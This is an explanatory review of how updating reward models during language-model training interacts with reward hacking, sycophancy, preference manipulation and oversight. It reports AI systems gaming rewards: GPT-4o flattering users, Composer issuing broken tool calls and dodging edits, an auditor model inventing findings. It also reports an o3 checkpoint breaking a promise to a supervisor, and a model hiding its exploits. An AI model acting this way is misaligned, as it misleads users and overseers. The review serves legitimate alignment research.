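The last two rows provide the most direct evidence about updating. One run used EvoRS's final reward from the first step, and the other reached it gradually. Reaching it gradually gave a much better result in role-play, but in writing the difference was only 0.7 points, and the fixed version had slightly less hacking. So updating helped mainly because it gave the policy different rewards at different stages of training, not only because it led to a better final reward. For instance, a penalty for a fault that appears late in training may do little for a policy that hasn't developed it yet.

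The evidence for a gain in writing is weak. Against the policy trained on a fixed rubric for each prompt, EvoRS won on 502 prompts, lost on 463 and tied on 29, which is not far from chance. In role-play, it won 145 of 194 comparisons. With the larger Qwen3-8B, EvoRS raised the role-play score from 64.5 to 66.4, a much smaller improvement than with Qwen3-4B.

The option to reject bad proposals and keep the current reward also helped. When Li, Chen and colleagues removed it, the role-play score fell from 65.7 to 63.9. *Reward Engine* (October 2026) is more cautious about changes. It tests a reward against counterexamples before use, checks every repair on the cases collected so far, and freezes the reward while it is in use.

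EvoRS has no outside check during training, but it does rely on judgements from GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the policy. Its measured gains could therefore reflect preferences that the final judges share with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6-Terra, which comes from the same developer, scored EvoRS 5.2 points above the starting model on role-play. The gain was 4.7 points with GLM-5.2 as judge and 4.4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a shared developer explains little of the result.

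Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a judge. In the role-play dialogues, 1.1% of sentences were repeats after training with EvoRS, compared with 7.0% before training and 15.8% after training with a fixed rubric for each prompt. The human checks used small samples. On 60 responses, a majority of human raters agreed with one auditor model about hacking 90% of the time. On 20 sets of responses, human rankings agreed with those of a panel of models on 71% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Li, Chen and colleagues used the panel's rankings as evidence that EvoRS's scores pointed in the right direction, but the panel included GPT-5.4 itself.

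### Borrowing accuracy from checkable tasks

Two other systems from 2026 look similar but use correct answers to determine how the grading should change. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLCER, in which the policy writes criteria for its own reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant explorations. A separate frozen model checks which attempts meet them. A criterion counts only if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with getting the right answer, and some attempts meet it while others don't. The policy gets a reward for the share of its criteria that count, so it keeps learning to write new ones as the old ones saturate.

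A criterion can fairly easily pass the correlation test by luck. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts are correct, and 8 of the 16 meet a criterion unrelated to correctness. The criterion passes if at least 5 of the 8 attempts that meet it are correct, which happens about 31% of the time. Such criteria add noise, but a useless one is unlikely to keep passing across many problems.

The rubrics became more informative during training, as their correlation with correct answers rose. When Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for useful criteria, the correlation stayed flat and the policy met its own criteria more and more easily. With an 8-billion-parameter model, RLCER averaged 48.3% over seven mathematics and science tests, compared with 46.9% for training on correct answers alone. With 4 billion parameters, the averages were 42.9% and 42.1%.

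In another experiment, the policy's reasoning improved even when its reward came only from the rubrics. Random scores in place of the rubric scores brought no improvement and some sudden drops in accuracy. Correct answers still determined which criteria counted, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can improve by its own standards alone. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works on tasks that can't be checked.

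*DCRL* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates both the reward model's weights and its rubric. After every pass through the training data, the policy's weights are copied into the reward model. The rubric has three levels. General "axioms", such as putting correctness above style, never change. "Theorems" change only when training moves to a new subject. The model rewrites the more detailed "corollaries" during training, using the policy's average advantage and its accuracy on the training problems.

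The paper proves that the difference between the policy and the reward model stays below 2Lδ, where δ limits how much the rubric can change in one update and L measures how strongly such changes affect the reward model. This is largely because the policy's weights are copied to the reward model, which leaves the two models different only in their instructions. The bound doesn't limit how far the reward can move from what people want. If the policy learns an error, copying its weights reproduces the error in the reward model, and the difference between them stays small.

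Qwen3-4B trained with DCRL averaged 52.0% on ten tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning, counting a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Training with a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B as the grader gave 45.5%, and training with rule-based rewards gave 41.5%. Exact answers or program tests determined these scores, so they didn't depend on the judgment of a related model. But the frozen grader had no rubric, so DCRL's 6.5-point lead over it combines the effect of having a rubric with the effect of updating it.

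Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an attempt to use checkable tasks to make grading more accurate on tasks that can't be checked. The model acts as a critic of its own responses, comparing them in pairs according to rubrics. During reinforcement learning, the developers kept training the critic on the policy's latest responses to checkable tasks. They used the updated critic to grade responses to uncheckable tasks, such as creative writing.

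This gives the critic a steady supply of correct labels, and an error that affects both kinds of task may show up in the checkable ones. If the critic prefers confident responses, training on confident wrong answers to mathematics problems can weaken that preference. The labels are much less useful for qualities that matter only in tasks that can't be checked, such as whether the critic overrates flowery prose or flattering advice, because mathematics problems contain no evidence about them.

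In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked first among open models on LMSYS Arena, where users vote between anonymous responses. Those votes came from people rather than a related model, but they reflect everything that went into Kimi K2, so they don't isolate the effect of updating the critic. Testing that effect would require training the same policy with a frozen critic and asking people to compare the two policies' responses on tasks that no program can check.

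## What can pull an updated reward away from what people want?

When no program can check an answer, human judgement is usually the best outside check. But people can be fooled, they sometimes reward flattery, and using an AI model can change what they want. A reward updated on their feedback picks up each of these effects. A policy can also have an incentive to influence the feedback that will shape its future reward.

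### Errors that labellers miss

A frozen reward model has learned the mistakes its labellers made before training. An updated one also learns the mistakes they make later, when the policy's errors may be harder to see.

Suppose a policy can give a correct but hesitant answer or a confident one with a hidden error. Labellers notice the error 40% of the time and otherwise prefer the confident answer, so the wrong answer wins 60% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula will score the wrong answer about 0.4 points higher. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, this difference makes the optimal policy's odds of giving the wrong answer about 58 times the reference policy's.

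Training favours the errors that labellers find hardest to spot. If labellers notice only 20% of the errors in the next batch, wrong answers win 80% of the comparisons. The retrained reward model then scores wrong answers about 1.4 points higher than correct ones, and the factor rises to about a million. More labels would not help, because the labellers' mistakes are systematic.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) links this weakness to the timing of the judgement. In standard RLHF, labellers judge a response after reading it, so training rewards anything in it that wins them over, including flattery, an authoritative tone and the omission of inconvenient facts.

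### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that the company released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

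OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

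A small change in the weights on different reward signals can pull the updated reward away from what people want. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. With 20% of the weight on user ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With 40%, it trails by 0.2. The policy then learns to flatter, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

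OpenAI's pre-release tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. User trials like this one measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was partly judging the update by the same kind of feedback that had trained it.

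By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI's account doesn't include an experiment that removed the user ratings but kept the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed is OpenAI's judgement and was not measured.

### What happens when users' hearts become a reward

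Meta ran a controlled comparison, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Meta first trained a reward model to predict whether a user of its Meta AI chatbot would give a response a heart, which happens for only about 0.1% of responses. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying the weight of this prediction relative to separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Randomly assigned users sent each version at least a million prompts.

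| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one in the training data. The version that put the highest weight on hearts learned to exploit this, a form of reward hacking, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

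Retraining the reward model on new reactions might correct the goodbyes, because users probably give few hearts to a chatbot that keeps trying to end the conversation. It would not correct the loss of helpfulness, because hearts were an incomplete measure of what people want. Users gave more hearts to the version with the lower helpfulness score, about 1,280 per million responses instead of 1,000, so new data would confirm that its style earns hearts. The reward model already predicted hearts accurately. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from users.

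Part of the 16% drop in the helpfulness score could reflect disagreement between expert annotators and ordinary users. The score comes from another reward model, trained on the annotators' choices, and Han and colleagues turned to hearts because annotators may not share users' priorities. But the heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, since users can't reward accuracy they can't check, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would stop a policy from sacrificing helpfulness to gain hearts.

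### Training on live users every few hours

Some developers now train on users' behaviour almost continuously. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents learn from whatever follows each action, such as a user's reply or a program's output. Cursor, which makes a code editor, already does something similar with its coding model, Composer, and described it in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026).

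Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version of Composer, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result for regressions. It can release a new version every five hours. In a trial with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer also exploited the reward in two ways. It has to issue a valid tool call to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any interaction with an invalid call, and Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. With a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.6 points on average, while a discarded broken call receives no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

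The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could not lose points for code it had not written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions were useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

In both cases, the rules for turning behaviour into reward were at fault, so collecting more data under the same rules would have repeated the problem.

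Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide, because real users are trying to get something done and will react when the model fails them. The argument is convincing for these two exploits, since a programmer who wanted an edit and got a needless question is likely to be annoyed. It is less convincing for flattery, because users who enjoy it have no reason to complain. In the GPT-4o trial, users approved of the behaviour that OpenAI later removed.

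### Whose preferences count when they change?

Even feedback from careful, well-informed people may not settle what to reward if the AI model has changed what they want. Carroll and colleagues study this with the example of a recommender system that can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob currently scores any such recommendation −100, but he would score it +100 as a believer.

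If the reward is continuously updated to match Bob's current preferences, showing him conspiracy theories three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because his preferences change after the first. That beats leaving him alone. A reward frozen at his original preferences gives −300 for the same three showings, so the system leaves him alone.

Freezing works well here only because Bob was not yet a believer when developers learned his preferences. If he had been, the frozen reward would favour keeping him a believer, and would favour converting him back if he changed his mind on his own. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Periodic retraining may not undo it, because a person whom the system has kept in one state of mind may say he wants to stay in it.

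A frozen reward can even cause people to lose the preferences it encodes. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. An assistant that maximises his present ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and continues to do so after he no longer wants to be one, because its reward still reflects his old ambition.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count:

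| The AI model's actions are judged by | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Can reward changing those preferences |
| Their preferences at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Their preferences at the start | Can lock them in |
| The preferences they would have had without the AI model | Rules out help in improving on them, and can still reward influence |
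| Their preferences at each moment, provided the AI model doesn't alter how they develop | May allow almost no action |
| Their present preferences, looking only one step ahead | Still allows clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | May allow only inaction |

The first rule adds up scores from different versions of Bob as if they were on the same scale. A defender of the rule could say that converting Bob was right if he is truly more satisfied as a believer, but adding scores this way can favor an option that both versions reject. Suppose a person normally gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, but after being influenced gives 25 points to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Both versions prefer to be left alone. Yet the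 rule favors influencing the person at every step, because that earns 20 points a step after the first, compared with 5 a step for never influencing them.

These small examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users. They also assume that developers know everyone's preferences exactly, so better measurement would not remove the problem. When developers choose when to retrain a reward model and on whose feedback, they are partly choosing which version of a person counts, even if their reasons are technical.

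### A child who can choose which parent to ask

Flattery, hearts and broken tool calls all raised a policy's reward under the reward function in place at the time. A policy might also gain by influencing later updates to that function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that learn their reward function while maximising it.

The paper's main example is a child choosing a career. The child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well in, so the child's reward is 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether this is a good way to learn depends on what the parents would say.

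Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father leads to a reward of 1, so a child who maximises reward asks the mother. This process is riggable because the child picks the answer that leads to more reward instead of learning which career is right.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. The child can't shift the expected result, so the process is unriggable. But the child can still influence it, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.

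Finally, suppose the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know what they will say. Asking either one reveals an answer that was already settled, so this process is uninfluenceable.

In general, let h be everything the agent does and observes, and R the reward function it ends up with. Learning is unriggable if the average R that the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows. It is uninfluenceable if

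P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over every possible environment μ. The environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one. The agent's actions and observations matter only as evidence about which environment it is in.

An unriggable process can still be manipulated. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can press a button so that it earns the point if its opponent wins instead. The process is unriggable because the chance that the agent is rewarded for a white win is 50% whether or not it presses the button. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent's best policy is to press the button and lose.

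Riggable processes can even lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the mother says "banker", the father says "doctor", and asking the mother takes away 1 point whichever career the child ends up in. Asking her is then worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. The child still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father gives 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy accept a guaranteed loss of this kind.

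### Rewarding what people would have said

Their remedy is to base the reward on what the agent would have learned if it had followed some fixed default policy. In their example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope over the next hour can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise what someone would have written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because its own message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

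Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. The agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, and each move cost 0.1 points. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treated whatever she would say as correct. The table gives the reward each agent's best policy really earned by that standard:

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
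|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent wasted moves asking the mother a question whose answer was certain, because only hearing the answer would set its reward. In the second row, it avoided both parents. Its reward was an even mixture of the two careers until someone answered, so it went straight for the money and expected 4.9 points that the correct reward would not have given. In the third row, it asked the father because he was closer. The two agents did equally well only when the parents always agreed. The mother's answer was correct by definition, which favours the agent built around it, but avoiding both parents is a failure by any standard, since both would have said the same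 thing.

The remedy requires accurately predicting what people would have said in a situation that never happened. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) discusses an alternative that treats feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward. For this to work, designers have to supply an accurate model of how people's feedback relates to what they want. The usual model assumes that people choose more or less rationally, as the Bradley-Terry formula does, and doesn't account for labels that the policy has corrupted.

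The main reason to update a reward model during training is to correct the reward partway through. But according to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. In RLHF, a rough version of the counterfactual remedy would be to take labels only from people who haven't used the current policy. This would protect against slow changes in users' preferences, but it wouldn't stop a single response from fooling the person who reads it.

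### Does ordinary training create this incentive?

Armstrong and colleagues' agent plans ahead, knowing how its actions will affect its reward. The usual updates to a language model take much less of the future into account. Suppose a flattering response wins a comparison, and next week's reward model scores flattery higher as a result. The original response was credited only with its score from this week's model, and neither PPO nor GRPO credits it with the higher scores that later responses receive. Training therefore gives the policy no direct incentive to influence the next reward model.

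Everitt and colleagues make this argument precise. In their example, an agent on a grid should deliver diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly pays for rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake. Other squares let the agent change the reward settings itself. An ordinary agent maximises

R(S₁; θ₁) + R(S₂; θ₂) + R(S₃; θ₃) + …

where S is the state of the world at each step and θ the reward settings at that step. Its best plan is to make both rocks and diamonds pay, then deliver everything. Now suppose the agent instead judges the whole future by its present settings:

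R(S₁; θ₁) + R(S₂; θ₁) + R(S₃; θ₁) + …

More generous settings later no longer add to the total. But this agent may still resist correction, depending on whether it plans for the fact that new settings will change its later behaviour. If it does, it avoids the user so that it can keep delivering rocks. If it doesn't, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and delivers diamonds.

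Ordinary RLHF resembles the last case. The proof assumes that the reward settings affect the world only through the agent's actions, and rewards depend on the state of the world rather than on the settings.

A policy can affect the next reward model even if it has no incentive to change it. As Gauthier and colleagues showed, retraining can reinforce the errors that a policy exploits. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) likewise note that removing an incentive for some behaviour doesn't prevent it from occurring by accident.

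### When short-sighted training isn't short-sighted enough

The argument also doesn't cover influence that raises the reward immediately, as when a response misleads the current reward model or labeller into giving it a higher score. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which the agent corrupts the information its reward depends on. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. The same applies when a policy helps produce its own grades, as in the self-grading runs that collapsed onto a single answer.

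The incentive to influence people over time returns when a reward covers a longer period. If developers score a whole conversation, or whether a user comes back next week, an early response gets credit for later approval, including approval it gained by changing the user.

Periodic retraining can create this incentive even in a system that makes one decision at a time. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that predicts how long a user's whole session will last after each possible video, picks the video with the highest prediction and retrains on the results. Suppose a session has two videos, and a viewer watches an ordinary video for 10 minutes. They watch video B for only 5 minutes, but it gives them a taste for a certain genre, and they then watch a video in that genre for 30.

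At first the recommender follows B with that genre only 10% of the time, so sessions that begin with B average 5 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 17 minutes. Ordinary sessions last 20, so it avoids B. But it learns from the few exceptions that viewers of B should get the genre next. In the next round, the occasional session that begins with B lasts 35 minutes. After another retraining, the recommender starts with B every time. Although it never planned more than one video ahead, it now changes viewers' tastes to lengthen their sessions.

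Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle amounts to long-term reinforcement learning if the predictions become accurate enough. In real recommenders, errors, changing audiences and rules that add variety could all weaken the effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

In its first statement on the GPT-4o episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help against flattery that users come to regret. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to discourage clickbait, which attracts clicks now but loses trust later. But a longer horizon also rewards slower kinds of influence that a short one would never have rewarded. Carroll and colleagues find no horizon that removes every incentive to influence people.

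### Incentives that selection can reveal

A short-sighted update rule can also be part of a larger process that looks further ahead. Krueger and colleagues built simple tests for this, including one in which a model predicts two random numbers at every step, each averaging zero. The best prediction for the current step is zero for both. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other non-random at the next step, and so easy to predict.

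If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions give an average squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number raises its error from 1 to about 1.25 but soon lowers the other number's error to zero, for a total of about 1.25. Ordinary training never produces this strategy, because at any single step the higher prediction only adds 0.25 to the error, so each update pushes the prediction back towards zero.

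The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Models that happened to predict above 0.5 made their own task easier, so they did better and were copied. The measure of success was the same as before, and each model still learned one step at a time. In a simulated news recommender, the same kind of selection produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

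Developers of language models also apply selection when they train several candidates, try them on users and release the one that does best. OpenAI relied on such a trial when it launched the GPT-4o update, and Nie and colleagues tested Meta's new versions on users for a week at a time. A version that makes its users easier to please during the trial has an advantage, even if no single update rewarded that change. Choosing among a few candidates every month or so applies far less selection pressure than population-based training, so the effect is probably small for now. It would grow with more candidates, longer trials and more frequent releases. It also depends on the kind of test. Cursor can release a version every five hours, but it first checks each one on fixed tests, where a change in users' habits can't raise the score.

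Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. It rotates the models among separate copies of the environment, so that a model that changes one copy has moved on before it can benefit. The language-model equivalent would be to give each candidate a new group of users at short intervals. Context swapping worked in the simple tests but did not work well in the simulated news recommender.

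## What do overseers lose when the reward keeps changing, and what can they do?

Overseers, such as a developer's safety staff or outside auditors, are responsible for checking a training run. If the reward model is frozen, they can examine it before training and know that it will produce every reward. If it keeps changing, they can examine only the first version in advance. PRIME updated its reward model at every step, so its run of 240 steps used about 240 versions.

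An audit of only the final reward model can miss flaws that the policy learned from earlier versions. Suppose version 3 rewards invented citations and version 4 penalises them. If training ends soon after the update, the policy may still invent citations, and an audit of version 4 will find nothing wrong.

Overseers may also learn little about later versions by auditing the first. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 runs in which a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model rated its own answers from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and was trained with those ratings as its reward. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. After 600 steps, some policies claimed to have feelings, while others wrote like party loyalists or produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls this a toy project, and grading without criteria is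 an extreme case. But because all the runs began with the same grader, auditing it could not have predicted which kind of policy a given run would produce.

### Faults that only training reveals

In return, updating lets overseers correct faults that the policy discovers during training, which a frozen reward leaves open.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into such faults when they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. One early reward measured how concerning the findings were, and another was pass-or-fail for investigating models in which they had planted a behaviour. Haiku learned to hack these rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then switched to a judge that compares two investigations of the same model, but they also had to include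 models with no planted behaviour to keep false alarms rare. With those models making up half of each batch, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The experiments compared separate training setups and didn't update the reward within a run. A developer who can afford to restart training can therefore correct a fault in the reward and still give overseers a single reward to examine. If a run is very expensive, updating the reward partway through may be the only practical correction.

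### Which version taught the behaviour?

Overseers who find an unwanted behaviour will want to know which reward version caused it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula, inspired by population genetics, for how fast a behaviour spreads under GRPO:

gain per batch = c × f × A

Here f is the fraction of responses that show the behaviour, A is their average normalised advantage, and c is a constant of the training recipe. The gain is the increase in the logarithm of the behaviour's weight in the policy. With c fitted on a single run, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.79 with the gains in reward across 318 runs.

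The formula also shows why it is hard to blame one version of the reward model for a behaviour. Suppose version 1 strongly favours a behaviour (A = 1) while it appears in 1% of responses, and version 2 slightly favours it (A = 0.1) once it appears in 20%. The gain per batch is 0.01c under version 1 and 0.02c under version 2. Version 2 spread the behaviour faster, but the behaviour might never have become common enough for that without version 1.

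Reading each version's criteria may not help overseers predict which traits it will reinforce. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small simulated policy was trained with GRPO. One of its traits was not in the reward function but was correlated with the quality being rewarded. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. For example, if confident answers are more accurate, a reward for accuracy can also make confidence more common. A trait can spread this way only if some responses already display it.

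Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used more than 100 sequences of training tasks to study how an agent's training history affects its behaviour in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Developers of a large language model usually have only one training history, so they can't easily see what would have happened if one version of the reward had been different.

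Overseers can, however, use the Beam formula before an update. By scoring a sample of the current policy's responses with the proposed version of the reward model, they can estimate f × A for each behaviour they track and see which behaviours the update would encourage.

### A reward curve with a break in it

Suppose the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8, developers retrain the reward model, and the average drops to 0.4 before climbing to 0.7. The drop might mean the new version is stricter, its scale has shifted, or many high-scoring responses were exploits. Since preference data leave the overall level of the scores arbitrary, overseers can't tell from the combined reward curve whether the final policy is better than the one before the update.

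Overseers can recover some of this information by saving both policies and scoring their responses to the same prompts with both versions:

| | Policy before the update | Policy after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| New reward model | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The policy got worse according to the old version's scores but better according to the new version's, so deciding whether the training helped requires an outside check.

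### Errors that the grader and policy share

A grader is most useful when its mistakes differ from the policy's. Suppose 20% of the policy's answers contain an error. If the grader misses 10% of those errors, 2% of all answers contain an undetected error. If the grader has learned the same mistakes as the policy and misses 80% of the errors, that share rises to 16%.

Updating can create this overlap when the new labels come from the policy or a related model, or when developers copy the policy's weights into the grader, as in DCRL. One of Zhong's policies hacked its own ratings by writing "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10." The model already had this bias in a test before training, when it gave a single number in 71 of its ratings and 42 of those were 9s.

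### Exploits that nobody noticed

Overseers can deliberately correct only the faults they know about. Suppose a reward model has 50 obvious faults and 50 subtle ones, and each update fixes 60% of the remaining obvious faults and 5% of the remaining subtle ones. After four updates, about one obvious fault and 41 subtle ones are left. The reward model is much better, but 97% of its remaining faults are subtle, so exploitation will probably be hard to see. In experiments, models trained against a detector of bad behaviour have sometimes learned to evade the detector while keeping the behaviour.

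A frozen reward would have left all 100 faults unfixed. Its only advantage here is that overseers would probably notice a policy exploiting the obvious ones.

Auditors can practise on models whose hidden behaviour is already known. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of a model that exploits biases in reward models while concealing that it does so. Four human teams had practised auditing the original, and the methods they developed influenced later audits of production models.

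### Do models learn to please the grader?

A policy can exploit a reward without knowing that a grader exists. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn high reward and acts accordingly. A game-playing program that spins a boat in circles to collect points is hacking the reward with no concept of a grader. A coding model that decides against faking its test results because a grader would probably catch it is seeking reward without hacking. Its code is acceptable, but only because of what the model believes about the grader.

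Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking in checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the alternative. The other set reversed these preferences. The measure is

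grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the style when the other party prefers it)

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the other party, and 0 for one that ignores both. Højmark and colleagues put the preferences in training documents because a capable model might not believe preferences stated in a prompt, or might treat the prompt as a test.

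Across 14 coding tests, the gap trended upward during the run, while the model's choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
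|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was far more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it believed the company's leaders wanted the task finished no matter what.

The measure also worked on models with known tendencies. The researchers trained three copies of an open model, one to flatter users, one to flatter graders and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. Each copy's largest gap favoured the party it was trained to flatter. A separate copy that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

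The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with answer checkers, and did not replicate the effect. The o3 results also come from a single run, and the strength of the trend varied between tests.

### Why the tendency might spread

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework that separates the training pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* makes a similar prediction using a simpler model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

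Suppose training covers ten kinds of task, each with its own exploit. Each exploit earns reward in a tenth of the training, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all of it. If Olmo 3's training was less varied than o3's, this could help explain why the two models differed, but the replication doesn't test that.

### Does an update change what a model values?

None of these experiments compared frozen and updated graders, so any conclusion about updating is an inference. Suppose overseers discover that the policy breaks promises and retrain the reward model to penalise this. The policy might come to value honesty more, or it might learn only that graders now punish broken promises. Either change would produce the same improvement in tests that resemble training.

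The o3 results make the less reassuring possibility plausible. Training on the documents didn't reward either copy of the late checkpoint for keeping promises, but changing its beliefs was enough to produce a large difference in honesty. Højmark and colleagues also mention preliminary evidence that alignment training carried over less well to new situations when a model was more aware of its graders.

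*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a framework in which high reward makes a behaviour more skilful and strengthens whatever motivation produced it. If a wish to be honest and a wish to please the grader would both lead a model to keep a promise, rewarding it for keeping the promise can strengthen either one.

Frequent updates to the reward model might favour working out what the current version rewards and producing that, because different versions score the policy over the run. Suppose flattery earns 1 point under version 1 and 0 under version 2, while working out what the current version rewards earns 0.8 under both. If version 1 is frozen, flattery earns more. If each version is used for half the run, flattery averages 0.5 and the other strategy still earns 0.8. But that strategy needs clues about which version is scoring, which the policy may not have. Honest answers would do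 better still if they earned 0.9 under both versions. Updates may therefore favour whatever the versions consistently reward, which can be what people want.

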